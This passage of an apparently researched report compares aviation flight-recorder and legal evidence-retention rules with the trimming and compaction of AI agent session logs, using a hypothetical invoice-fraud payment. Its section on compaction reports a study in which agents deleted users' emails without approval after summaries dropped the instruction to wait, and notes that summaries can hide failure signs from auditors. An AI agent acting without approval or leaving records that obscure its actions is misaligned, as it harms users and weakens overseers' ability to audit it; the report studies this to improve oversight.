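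AIN's *Regulations and Government* (2006), a trade news report, quotes the FAA's explanation that "convenience and a desire to reduce cost and complexity" had led to recorders storing filtered data. Designers had eliminated separate data paths, which left the recorder with the processed signal.

Developers of agent software face much the same choice. OpenClaw keeps the model's input separate from the stored record, while OpenAI's sample trimming class combines them.

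### Why some filtering can be undone

Filtering doesn't always destroy information. In a hypothetical example, a filter averages each new rudder reading with its previous output, starting from zero. One rudder swings hard from side to side, while another barely moves.

| Reading | Hard swings, actual | Hard swings, filtered | Slight movement, actual | Slight movement, filtered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
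| 1 | 8° | 4° | −2° | −1° |
| 2 | −8° | −2° | −3° | −2° |
| 3 | 8° | 3° | −2° | −2° |
| 4 | −8° | −2.5° | −3° | −2.5° |

If the recorder stores all four filtered values, an investigator who knows the formula can recover the originals by doubling each value and subtracting the one before it. For the third hard swing, that gives 2 × 3 − (−2) = 8.

If the recorder stores only readings 2 and 4, both rudders leave the same record, −2° and −2.5°, and no one can calculate which rudder produced it. Without the filter, both readings would have been −8° for the first rudder and −3° for the second.

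Boeing raised an example of this problem with the FAA. Its equipment processes some signals within microseconds, and the recorder then samples the result once a second, so no one can reconstruct the original signal from the recording.

### The US rule on filtered data

In 2006 the FAA proposed to ban filtering for a list of parameters. It defined filtering as almost any change to the original signal, and manufacturers objected that modern aircraft process signals routinely. The FAA had also come to see the problem on flight 587 as investigators' inability to reconstruct the actual rudder movements from the filtered data. In 2008 it proposed to allow filtering if the operator could show that accurate reconstruction was possible, and it adopted a version of this in 2010 as 14 CFR 121.346.

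Under the rule, a signal is filtered if anything has changed it, apart from changes necessary to:

- convert it from analog to digital;
- put it into a format the recorder can use;
- remove high-frequency components outside the range in which the sensor operates.

An airline may filter any parameter as long as the recorded value still meets the ordinary accuracy requirements, even when the parameter is changing and reversing direction as fast as it can. This matters because a filter can be accurate in calm flight but wrong during violent maneuvers, which investigators most need to see. The data from flight 587 did not meet the accuracy requirements.

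If filtering makes a value miss the requirements, the rule offers a way out for eight parameters only:

- the pilots' pitch, roll and rudder pedal inputs;
- the positions of the control surfaces for pitch, roll and yaw;
- the position of the throttle;
- the forces the pilots apply to the controls.

For these, the airline can either remove the filtering or show "by test and analysis" that it can reconstruct the original sensor value from the recorded data. The FAA must find the procedure and test results repeatable, and the airline must keep the documentation needed for the reconstruction. Airbus argued that it had already worked out how to reconstruct the values for its A300 and A310 airplanes, but the FAA replied that the NTSB had never formally endorsed the reconstruction for flight 587.

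The SEC similarly requires a firm to be able to re-create a modified record. The FAA also requires someone to test the reconstruction before anyone needs it, which would be useful for agent logs.

### What the FAA left off the list

The FAA's 2008 list of parameters was longer because the NTSB had asked for 14 more. Airbus and Boeing persuaded the FAA to drop most of the list, and their arguments are helpful for judging which tool outputs in an AI session log might be safe to shorten.

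Filtering distorts some parameters very little because they change slowly. Acceleration changes quickly, but aircraft vibration makes the unfiltered readings unusable. In both cases the FAA accepted the processed value because it was at least as useful to investigators as the raw one. The FAA kept the throttle on the list, even though the rules require only one sample a second, because its position shows how much thrust the pilot was commanding.

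Cockpit displays show smoothed values for heading and engine thrust because they are easier to read, and the flight recorder has to store the values shown to the crew. An investigator needs those values to understand why a pilot acted. Similarly, if an agent's harness shortened a tool output before passing it to the model, an investigator needs the shortened version to understand why the agent acted.

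The FAA also accepted that an "original sensor signal" can come from a system that combines several sensors, so an airline doesn't have to record every gyroscope reading behind an instrument. By the same reasoning, the original for a supplier lookup is the record that the database returned to the agent, and no one has to store every disk read behind it.

### Finding out whether a system filters

The FAA didn't know how many airplanes filtered critical data. The rule therefore gave each airline until October 2011 to check every airplane and record the result, and until April 2014 to fix any violation. Manufacturers wanted the rule to cover only new airplanes or newly modified recorder systems. The FAA refused, because that would have left existing filters in place.

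The FAA estimated that checking would cost about $310,000 in total, based on 25 hours of engineering for each aircraft model and 15 minutes of paperwork for each aircraft. Correcting a design was far more expensive. Airbus estimated that equipment alone would cost $25,000 to $40,000 for each affected A300 or A310. The FAA replied that those airplanes should have met the accuracy requirements anyway.

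An airline that finds no filtering must check again if a change to the recorder system would make it filter a listed parameter. Agent software changes much more often than aircraft, so a harness that an organization checked last year may have a different trimming rule today.

### The duty to preserve evidence after an accident

In routine operation, airlines must keep flight data until the airplane has flown another 25 hours, but they don't have to keep it longer than 60 days. If an accident or serious incident ends a flight, the airline must remove the recorder and keep its data for at least 60 days, or longer if the NTSB or the FAA asks.

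eCFR's *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* sets a broader duty. After an accident, the operator must preserve the wreckage and "all records" about the operation and maintenance of the aircraft and about its crew, including every recording, until the NTSB takes custody or releases them. It must also keep internal documents and memoranda about the event. The duty also covers serious incidents, such as an in-flight fire, a flight control failure or the loss of more than half of the cockpit displays.

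This duty is not limited to a list of parameters and has no fixed end date. A document the airline could have thrown away the day before becomes evidence because of what happened on the flight. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the international standard on accident investigation, likewise requires the country where an accident happens to protect the evidence.

The US rule allows people to move wreckage when necessary, for example to free someone trapped, but calls for sketches, notes and photographs of its original position if possible. New Zealand CAA rules have a similar provision and also let people disconnect the recorders, which keeps the evidence from being overwritten.

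For an agent, the corresponding step is to turn off trimming and scheduled deletion and copy the session log before anyone resumes the session. Some toolkits shorten the stored history the next time the agent adds to it, so asking the agent to explain what went wrong could destroy the evidence.

Aviation also lets some maintenance records expire. US airlines can generally discard the record of a routine job after a year, or once the job is repeated or superseded by other work. They must keep the record of the last complete overhaul until work of equivalent scope supersedes that overhaul. Records of the aircraft's current status, such as total flying time and the remaining life of parts with a fixed limit, pass to the new owner when an airline sells the aircraft.

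Once later work supersedes a maintenance job, the record of that job no longer describes the airplane's condition. Similarly, an agent's second test run replaces the first as evidence about the current code, but only the first run can explain an edit the agent made between them.

### Why voice recorders are moving from 2 hours to 25

A duty to preserve recordings doesn't help if the recorder has already erased them. In July 2017, an Air Canada Airbus A320 cleared to land on a runway in San Francisco lined up with a parallel taxiway instead. It descended to 100 feet and flew over two waiting airplanes before it began to climb. By the time Air Canada officials learned how serious the incident was, the cockpit voice recorder had overwritten the audio. The NTSB still identified several safety problems, but it had no direct evidence of how the crew made decisions or what they thought they were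 seeing.

A crash usually cuts electrical power, which stops the cockpit voice recorder and preserves the last two hours of audio. After a less severe incident, the recorder keeps running unless the crew switches it off. Alaska Airlines flight 1282 lost a panel from its fuselage in January 2024 and landed safely, but its recorder kept running and recorded over the event.

Agent logs have the same weakness. When an agent crashes, its log ends at the failure. But an agent that pays the wrong account keeps working, and its later steps can cause the harness to clear the outputs that led to the payment.

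The list of events that operators must report also has a gap, because it includes landing on a taxiway but doesn't mention descending toward one and climbing away. An organization that preserves agent logs only after a defined incident could similarly lose the logs of near misses.

In 2018 the NTSB recommended 25-hour recorders and listed 14 events between 2003 and 2018 in which recorders had overwritten the evidence. By January 31, 2024, it had counted at least 14 more. Congress made 25-hour recorders mandatory for airliners that May, and the FAA issued its own rule in February 2026. FAA's *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)*, a notice from August 2026, gives these dates:

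| Aircraft | When a 25-hour recorder is mandatory |
| --- | --- |
| New airliners | If built on or after May 16, 2025 |
| Other new aircraft of at least 59,525 pounds with 29 or fewer seats | If built on or after February 2, 2027 |
| Other new aircraft below that weight | If built on or after February 2, 2029 |
| Existing airliners | By May 16, 2030 |

The middle two rows cover only aircraft already required to carry a voice recorder. European and international standards have called for 25 hours of voice recording on large new commercial aircraft since January 2021.

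The FAA found that a 25-hour recorder costs at most about $5,209 more than a two-hour one, and sometimes hardly any more. The two-hour limit had remained in place after the technical reason for it was gone. Claude Code's default of deleting sessions after 30 days could also be too short. If Northfield Paper, the supplier in the invoice example, asks about its missing payment after six weeks, the session log will normally be gone.

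### How far the comparison applies to tool outputs

Aviation's filtered-data rule supports the principle that software shouldn't irreversibly change the tool outputs most likely to explain a serious mistake. Aviation practice doesn't support requiring organizations to keep every tool output forever. Flight recorders leave out most of what happens on an airplane, and airlines may erase the data from uneventful flights within weeks.

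Under that principle, stripping metadata that repeats on every line of a log is harmless if a program can restore it. Replacing a file's contents with a reference to an exact version in an archive could also be acceptable, if someone tests the retrieval and the archive lasts as long as the log. Cutting the middle out of a supplier record or summarizing it is not acceptable, because the missing content can't be reconstructed from the text that remains.

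The comparison is weaker for choosing which outputs are critical. Aviation authorities have revised their list of parameters over decades of accidents. FAA's *Flight Recorders and Cockpit Voice Recorders* (1987), for example, required older airliner designs to carry digital recorders with additional parameters, after a review of accident files showed how often metal-foil recorders failed. Agents have no such history, and a general-purpose agent can call tools that its developers never anticipated. But a company could write its own short list for a repeated task. An agent that pays invoices would need the account on the invoice, the account on file and the account it paid, and those three numbers would have exposed the Northfield fraud.

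Because physics links an airplane's movements to one another, accident investigators can also use accelerations to check a doubtful rudder position. Auditors can't check a database reply against the rest of the log in the same way. The payment to the account ending 7720 would look the same whether the supplier record listed 7720 or 3158.

Aviation and AI agents differ most in how people discover that something has gone wrong. Airlines can safely erase data from ordinary flights because a crash is obvious. An agent's wrong payment can look correct, and an auditor may need the tool outputs to discover the mistake. A retention rule modeled on aviation would therefore have to require keeping agent logs for much longer than 60 days, even when no one has noticed a problem.

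## What courts and AI laws say about originals, summaries and deletion

Suppose Northfield Paper sues the company whose agent sent a fraudster the $18,400 that the company still owes Northfield. Some US courts have divided such losses by asking which side could more easily have prevented the fraud. The case could therefore depend on whether the agent had the right account number in its context when it paid. A claim this small would normally go to a state court, but many states model their evidence rules on the federal ones. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2024) includes amendments through December 1, 2024, when a new version of the rule on summaries took effect.

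### Getting the log admitted

Hearsay is an out-of-court statement that a party offers to prove that what it says is true. Courts normally exclude it because the other side can't cross-examine whoever made it. Under the rules, only a person can make a statement, so a payment system's automatic receipt generally isn't hearsay. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) says the hearsay rule probably doesn't apply to AI output either. Furman is the federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts these rules.

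An agent's log also contains text that people wrote, such as the user's instruction to pay the invoice. Rule 803(6), the business-records exception, can let this in. Open Casebook's *803(6) and 902(10)* reproduces its main conditions:

- Someone with knowledge made the record, or supplied the information in it, at or near the time of the event.
- The business kept the record as part of a regular activity, and making such records was its regular practice.
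- A custodian or another qualified witness confirms all this, in testimony or in writing.

The other side can still keep the record out by showing that its source or the way it was prepared makes it untrustworthy.

A log easily meets the timing condition if the harness writes each message to disk as it arrives. A compaction summary may not, because a model may write it hours after the events. It is also unsettled whether a model can be "someone with knowledge". Northfield could argue that the summary is untrustworthy if it came from the same model whose conduct is in dispute.

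Many tool outputs need no hearsay exception because a party offers them to show what the agent read, whether or not it was true. The invoice can serve this purpose even though its account number is false, and so can the supplier record. With only a trimmed log, the company would have to prove what the agent read in some other way.

The company must also show that the log is genuine. Since December 2017, two rules have let a party do this with a written certificate from a qualified person, usually without calling a technician to testify. Rule 902(13) covers records from an electronic system that produces accurate results. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file. The person certifying a copy usually compares its hash, a short value computed from the data, with the original's. If the hashes match, the copy is the same as the original.

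If the company first hashes the log after trimming it, the certificate can prove that nobody has altered the trimmed log since, but it can't show what the trimming removed. Under Rule 902(13), an engineer could probably certify that a harness copies tool outputs into a file correctly, but would have a much harder time certifying that a model summarizes them accurately.

A proposed Rule 707 would directly address the reliability of AI output. Under the May 2026 draft in Furman's report, if AI output would count as expert testimony coming from a person, a party offering it without an expert witness would have to meet the standards for expert testimony. The party would ordinarily still need an expert to explain how the system works. The draft's explanatory note lists things a court would usually review, including "what records the system keeps, what is deleted" and whether anyone can reproduce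 or audit the output.

The draft would apply to only part of an agent's log. Comparing two account numbers takes no expertise, so the draft probably wouldn't cover the entry "Details match". An agent's judgment that an invoice looked genuine, based on patterns in thousands of others, would be closer to an expert opinion.

Rule 707 is not in force. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that Furman's committee decided in May to consult technical experts before going further, and that the committee above it sent the proposal back for more study in June. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) said the rule was more than three years from taking effect at the earliest.

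### When a summary can replace the original

Rule 1002 requires the original of a writing or recording when a party wants to prove its content. It doesn't apply to every fact that a document mentions. The company can use a witness or its bank to prove that it paid $18,400. But if it wants to prove what the supplier record contained when the agent looked it up, Rule 1002 applies.

For electronic data, any printout or screen display that accurately reflects the information counts as an original. Rule 1003 also allows an exact copy unless there is a genuine question about the original's authenticity or using the copy would be unfair. A compaction summary doesn't count as a copy because it doesn't reproduce the text it replaces. A trimmed log reproduces some of the text, but under Rule 106 Northfield could insist that the court also see any removed part that should in fairness be considered with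 it.

Under Rule 1004, if all the originals are gone, a party can prove their content with other evidence, unless that party destroyed them in bad faith. The rule doesn't rank types of substitute evidence, so a summary is not automatically worse than a witness's memory. Routine compaction months before anyone complained would rarely be bad faith. Without bad faith, the company could offer the line "Details match. Paid $18,400" as evidence, and the jury would decide whether to believe it.

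Rule 1006 covers summaries of material too voluminous to examine conveniently in court. The 2024 amendment made clear that such a summary is itself evidence, whether or not anyone has introduced the underlying material. It also put charts that only help a jury follow the argument under a separate rule. The party offering the summary must make the originals or exact copies available to the other parties for examination or copying, and the court can order that party to produce them in court.

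A 70 MB session log would easily count as voluminous. But if the company kept only the compaction summary, it would have no original to make available and couldn't use Rule 1006. Even with the full log, it would do better to have someone prepare a new summary for trial, because the compaction summary is meant to help an agent continue its work and may leave out whatever the dispute is about.

| What the company still has | Can it use this to prove what the tools returned? |
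| --- | --- |
| Exact copy of the full log | Usually yes, under Rule 1003 |
| Trimmed log, with the full log in a backup | Yes, from the backup |
| Summary of a long session, with the full log available to the other side | Possibly, under Rule 1006 |
| Summary only, after good-faith deletion | Possibly, under Rule 1004, but a jury may give it little weight |
| Summary only, after the company destroyed the log in bad faith | No, under Rule 1004 |

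The table assumes that the evidence passes the other tests, including hearsay and authenticity.

### When deletion leads to sanctions

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) governs the loss of electronic evidence. It applies only if a party should have preserved the information for litigation, lost it by failing to take reasonable steps to preserve it, and can't restore or replace it. If Northfield's old account details survive in the supplier database's history, the rule may not apply.

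The duty to preserve evidence can begin before anyone sues. Under the rulings of the federal appeals court that covers New York, it arises when a party has notice that evidence is relevant to litigation, or should have known that it may be relevant to a future case. The party must then suspend routine deletion of the relevant material, which is called a litigation hold.

Suppose Claude Code's default setting deletes the agent's log on day 30, and Northfield first asks about its money on day 42. If the company had no earlier warning, it has probably not violated Rule 37(e). But if Northfield's lawyer sends a letter on day 20 threatening to sue, the company would probably violate the rule by letting the deletion go ahead, or by letting its harness keep trimming the stored history after the letter arrives.

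According to the official note to Rule 37(e), a separate obligation to keep information, such as one under another law, doesn't necessarily create a duty to preserve it for a particular lawsuit. A broker-dealer that deletes an invoice too early could therefore violate SEC recordkeeping rules without violating Rule 37(e).

If the loss harms Northfield, the court may order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm. For example, it might let Northfield tell the jury about the missing log, or stop the company from relying on what remains. The harshest sanctions require a finding that the company acted with "intent to deprive" Northfield of the evidence. The court may then tell the jury to presume that the log was unfavorable to the company, or decide the case against the company. Carelessness, even gross negligence, isn't enough for these sanctions.

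Intent can be hard to infer from software settings. A 30-day deletion timer that the company never changed suggests neglect, but shortening it the day after a lawyer's letter would look much more deliberate.

### The order that OpenAI keep deleted chats

The best-known dispute over deleted AI logs arose in the lawsuit The New York Times filed against OpenAI in December 2023. The Times alleged that OpenAI had trained its models on Times articles without permission and that ChatGPT could reproduce them. Stored ChatGPT conversations, called output logs, could show how often it did so. OpenAI kept tens of billions of these logs but deleted others, including those users asked it to delete.

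In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to preserve everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymize the chats that users wanted deleted. By May, OpenAI had not said it would do so without a court order. Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, then directed the company to "preserve and segregate" all output logs it would otherwise delete from then on, even when a user had requested deletion or a privacy law required it.

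The next day, OpenAI (2025) asked for reconsideration, arguing that the order overrode its legal and contractual commitments to hundreds of millions of people and to businesses and governments. It also argued that the deleted chats would add nothing useful to the tens of billions it already had. Wang rejected the request on May 16, recalling a hypothetical from the January hearing in which someone uses ChatGPT to get around the Times's paywall, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete the chats. If such users delete chats more often than others, the remaining logs will understate the copying, even if there are tens of billions of them.

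In June the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order. He called it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they may have been infringing copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

Deletion by rule can skew agent logs in the same way. If a harness keeps only the five most recent tool results, an auditor will see mostly what agents looked up near the end of each session. Errors that began with an early lookup will be underrepresented, however many sessions the auditor samples.

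According to Mashable's *Judge lifts order requiring OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs* (2025), Wang ended the continuing duty on October 9, and with a few exceptions OpenAI no longer had to keep logs past September 26. The two sides had negotiated the change. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, as Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025) explains. The blanket duty lasted about four and a half months and was never a general rule that AI companies must keep every chat.

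The parties then fought over access to the logs OpenAI had kept. In January 2026, Stein upheld orders requiring OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more and put off a decision on sanctions.

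News Plaintiffs (2026), a motion by the Times and other publishers, asked for sanctions in July. It alleges that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the suit began and kept deleting after the May order. It also alleges that OpenAI had to replace more than a million of the 20 million chats in the sample because it had deleted the ones originally selected. The publishers say OpenAI intended to deprive them of the evidence. They cite its statements that it couldn't search its logs, and say it already had tools to do so.

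OpenAI disputes the news publishers' motion for sanctions. In August it accused them of trying to "rewrite history", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). It also argued that the motion rests on routine practices in a heavily litigated case, according to *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (Mealey's, 2026).

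The publishers also object that OpenAI made tens of billions of logs unsearchable by compressing them for long-term storage. This is ordinary data compression, which a program can reverse, and an OpenAI engineer gave the court cost estimates for retrieving and decompressing 20 million conversations. Rule 37(e) fits this complaint less well than the one about deletion, because the compressed logs still exist. Compacting the only copy of a log is much closer to deletion.

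Privacy measures can also make a log unusable. When OpenAI first produced the 20 million chats, an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions, an average of more than a thousand in each of the roughly 15 million logs affected. The motion quotes the court as calling the result "unusable", and OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions in January 2026.

### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

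US evidence rules mostly deal with whatever logs a company already has, while the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to generate logs. High-risk systems include those used to screen job applicants or assess a person's creditworthiness. An agent that only pays supplier invoices generally wouldn't count as high-risk.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks from the system or substantial changes to it, and to helping both the provider and the deployer, the organization that uses the system, monitor it once it is on the market. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Financial institutions keep these logs as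 part of the records that financial law already requires.

The Act doesn't require a log to contain every tool output. Among high-risk systems, it specifically requires input data only for those that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. Their logs must name the database searched and include the input data that led to a match. But one of the purposes the Act gives for logging is to identify risks. If a hiring agent rejects a candidate after misreading a diploma, a log that contains the rejection but nothing the agent read would be of little use for that purpose. Trimming by age alone is therefore hard to reconcile with Article 12, although the Act leaves room for shorter records that still serve its purposes.

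These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, agreed to postpone them. The new dates are December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

The six-month minimum also has an exception. It gives way where EU or national law provides otherwise, and the Act singles out data-protection law.

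### What US agencies may destroy

US federal agencies can't destroy federal records without authority from the National Archives. But using an AI platform does not by itself create a federal record, according to the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, which Fischer (2026), the acting chief records officer, sent to agencies on August 21, 2026. Whether the material is a record depends on what the agency does with it, such as relying on it for a decision, circulating it or saving it in an agency system for official business.

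In one of the memorandum's examples, an agency keeps an audit trail of everything its employees do on its AI platform. The trail isn't a record just because the agency keeps it, but when the security department suspects an employee of misusing resources and captures part of the trail for an investigation, that part becomes a record. An agency that relied on this distinction alone could delete its logs before anyone had a reason to investigate.

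Under the memorandum, agencies can destroy an "intermediary" record, one they use to create a later record, once the later record exists. This seems to allow them to delete tool outputs as soon as the agent has written its answer.

The underlying rule is narrower. The Department of Energy's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) about GRS 5.2, Transitory and Intermediary Records* (2023), updated in August 2026, explains that a record doesn't count as intermediary if the agency needs it for legal or fiscal obligations or as evidence of decision-making. Its examples of intermediary records include database queries run to write a report, rough calculations, and recordings made for writing detailed meeting minutes. The meeting recordings are a precedent for compaction, because the minutes replace them. But the rule excludes recordings of interviews and interrogations, where the exact words are more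 likely to matter. It also excludes early drafts with comments that show how someone reached a decision, if the final version doesn't capture those comments.

If an agency's agent searched 50 files to write a background report, most of the search results would be intermediary records. But if the agent paid Northfield, the supplier lookup would be evidence of why it paid that account, so the agency couldn't treat the lookup as an intermediary record.

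The memorandum is also a weak guide to agents, because none of the five common uses of AI it lists involves software that takes actions on its own. Those uses are answering research questions, summarizing documents, drafting, summarizing meetings and revising text. The memorandum expressly excludes privacy and the discovery of electronic evidence, so an agency facing a lawsuit would still have to preserve relevant logs.

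The Energy Department now requires its staff to destroy electronic intermediary records at 180 days. Previously, staff could keep them longer if the business needed them.

### Data-protection limits on keeping everything

Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets organizations collect only the personal data they need for their purposes and keep it in a form that identifies people only as long as those purposes require. California's privacy law likewise bars businesses from keeping personal information longer than is reasonably necessary for the purpose they disclosed.

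An AI agent asked to check one applicant's address may receive the whole personnel file as tool output, including a date of birth, salary history and notes about sick leave. If every tool output had to be kept forever, all of that would be copied into the session log and could remain there after the original file is deleted. A possible future audit is a poor justification for this under the GDPR, which requires an organization to specify its purposes and be able to show that it follows the rules.

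People can also demand erasure under Article 17 of the GDPR, but an organization can refuse where EU or national law obliges it to keep the data, or where it needs the data to bring or defend a legal claim. A retention duty under the AI Act could therefore justify keeping a hiring log for six months. A US court order like the one against OpenAI is a harder case, since the exception for legal obligations doesn't cover foreign law. A company would have to rely on another ground, such as the exception for legal claims.

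Trimming a log can serve a legitimate purpose under the GDPR, but current trimming tools are poorly suited to it. The Claude Code session distiller keeps the conversation word for word, so an applicant's medical details would remain if the agent had repeated them in a message. A compaction summary can also retain personal data. The GDPR's time limit on keeping personal data also applies to the distiller's backup of the original.

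Data-protection law can be a reason to keep records as well as to delete them. People can ask what data an organization holds about them, and when it has made a significant decision about them by purely automated means, they can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. An employer that erased everything its hiring agent had read would struggle to answer such a request from a rejected applicant.

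The conflict is also limited because the GDPR generally doesn't cover data about companies. If Northfield Paper is a corporation, the bank account ending 3158 is not personal data, and the GDPR gives no reason to delete it. The same 6,200-character record also contains the name and mobile number of Northfield's bookkeeper. These are personal data, and the payer doesn't need them to show which account it should have paid.

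## Measuring what a shortened log no longer shows

A company could delete the bookkeeper's mobile number from Northfield's supplier record at no cost to an auditor, but deleting the account number from the same record would hide the fraud. The amount of text removed is therefore a poor measure of what a log has lost. A better measure is what someone can still do with the shortened version, and published tests have asked three different questions:

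- Can the agent still finish its task?
- Can a reader retell what happened in the session?
- Can an investigator find the cause of a failure?

The compacted log in the invoice example does well on the first two. An agent could use the summary to move on to the next invoice, and a manager could use it to list every step the agent took, but neither would learn from it that the account numbers differed.

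### Whether the agent can finish its task

ithiria894, the developer of the session distiller, defends removing tool outputs by citing a study from JetBrains, which makes programming tools. Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity Trap*, ran a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems from the code-hosting site GitHub. In their preliminary runs, tool outputs made up about 84% of the tokens in an average turn.

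They compared three ways of handling the agent's context. The first kept everything. The second replaced each tool output with a placeholder once it was more than ten turns old. The third had a model summarize older turns, 21 at a time, and kept the latest ten unchanged. The table gives the share of problems solved and the average cost per problem. "Thinking" means the model reasoned at length before acting.

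| Model | Full history | Placeholders | Summaries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B (thinking) | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (thinking) | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

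Shortening the history cut costs by roughly half in four of the five setups, and it made no significant difference to the solve rate in the first four rows. In the last row, both methods did significantly worse than the full history, and summaries did five points worse than placeholders. ithiria894 therefore overstates the result by describing performance with placeholders and summaries as "identical".

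Two of the models also kept working longer with summaries than with placeholders. Lindenbauer and colleagues suspect that the summaries hid signs of failure that would otherwise have made the agent stop. An auditor who relied on those summaries could miss the signs too.

The study covered only programming, where tool outputs are unusually long, and Lindenbauer and colleagues warn that the result may not apply to agents whose tools return short answers. The right number of outputs to keep also depends on the harness. In a trial on 50 problems with a different agent, OpenHands, a ten-turn window sharply reduced performance, and placeholders matched summaries only after the researchers tuned the window.

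This study did not include an audit. A working agent can reopen a file or rerun a test to replace a removed output, but an auditor six months later usually can't.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found much the same with newer models on far longer tasks, such as rebuilding a program from scratch. Scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed whether compaction began at 160,000 or 380,000 tokens, although the lower threshold made GPT-5.4 compact many times in a single run. An older model, GPT-5.3-Codex, scored lower with early compaction on one of the three benchmarks. Salle and colleagues say scores mostly stayed stable because the goal never changes and the agent's work stays on disk, so the agent can recover most of what it loses by rereading its files.

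In one setup, the harness saved the complete history to a file before each compaction and gave the agent its location. Task scores were no better than with ordinary summaries. An auditor would want that file, but a company that judged its logs by task scores alone would conclude that it was worthless.

*CompAct-Bench* (2026), a newer test of twelve models, has the same limitation. It compacts runs partway through and measures whether the agent can still finish, but it starts from runs in which the agent succeeded, so the original runs contain no failure for an investigator to explain.

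### Instructions that disappear in a summary

If compaction drops a rule that existed only in the conversation, the agent can't reread it. In the program-rebuilding task, the user's first message banned copying the original program, using the internet, and submitting work derived from the original. Salle and colleagues found that, on average, the first summary left out about one of these three rules and the tenth left out about two. They tested only two programs, but they saw a similar pattern in real users' sessions, where compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to avoid roughly six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

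In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails to delete from an inbox and told it "don't act until I tell you to." In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted anything before compaction. After compaction and a message such as "continue", it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. In 28 of those 30, the instruction was missing from the summary. When the researchers repeated the instruction after compaction, the number fell to 13.

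In one session, the summary changed the job to deleting promotional and spam emails, and the agent then deleted ten. An auditor with only the summary and the later messages would see an agent doing what its user had asked.

Wang and colleagues built a test suite called ConPACT to measure the problem more widely. They wrote 15 constraints of this kind and inserted each one into 50 long sessions in each of three categories: chat, tool use and web research. After compaction, another model judged whether the constraint was still there. A person checked 50 of these judgments and agreed with all of them. On average, compaction kept 17% of the constraints.

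The results behind that 17% average range from 0 to 98%. Two of the methods included don't write summaries. One keeps the last five turns, the other deletes individual words, and both lost nearly every constraint. Without them, the average is about 23%. The best result came from GPT-5.4-mini with a prompt that OpenClaw uses, which has a heading for constraints and preferences. It kept 98% of constraints in the research sessions and 88% in the tool-use sessions, but under 7% in the chats. The average is therefore a good reason for caution, but it can't be used to predict how much a particular product will lose.

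The constraints in those sessions were artificial, and the researchers had stitched many of the sessions together from shorter ones, so they also tested 126 constraints that people had written in real GitHub issues. No method kept more than 28.6% of them. Severe compression is probably part of the reason, since the open models in the study typically reduced 100,000 tokens to between 350 and 860.

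To fix this, they had a small model read only the user's messages and keep a separate list of constraints, which the harness added to the summary. This kept more than 90% of the constraints in all three categories. A log that keeps the user's messages word for word, as the session distiller's does, doesn't have this problem. It can still lose a rule that the agent read in a document, such as a company's payment policy, because that text is a tool output.

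### Whether a reader can retell the session

ithiria894 tested the distiller by giving one AI agent the original log of a coding session and another agent the shortened log. Each reconstructed what had happened, and ithiria894 compared the two accounts on twelve points.

Both accounts covered five of the points: the project's goals, the market research, the design decisions, the changes to files and the program's modes. Three points appeared only in the account based on the original log, all of them details of bugs, such as an event that ended before it started. The other four points, including a change of search provider and the setup for uploading code, appeared only in the account based on the shortened log.

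ithiria894 puts the information retained at 85 to 90% but doesn't explain the calculation, and the twelve points don't produce that figure. The shortened log yielded five of the eight points that the other agent found in the original, or 63%. Counting every point that either agent found, it yielded nine of twelve and the original only eight.

The distiller can't add information, so the four extra points must have been in the original too, and the agent reading it overlooked them. ithiria894 reasonably suggests that they were buried under thousands of lines of tool output. The result therefore depended on how well each agent read its log as well as on what the log contained. Two agents reading the same file might also have produced different lists, and with one session and one attempt each, nobody can tell how much of the difference was chance.

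The pattern of losses is more believable than the percentage because the distiller cuts the middle out of long command outputs, where specific error messages often appear. A reader can retell the session quite well without those messages, but an investigator would look for them first.

### Finding the cause is hard even with complete logs

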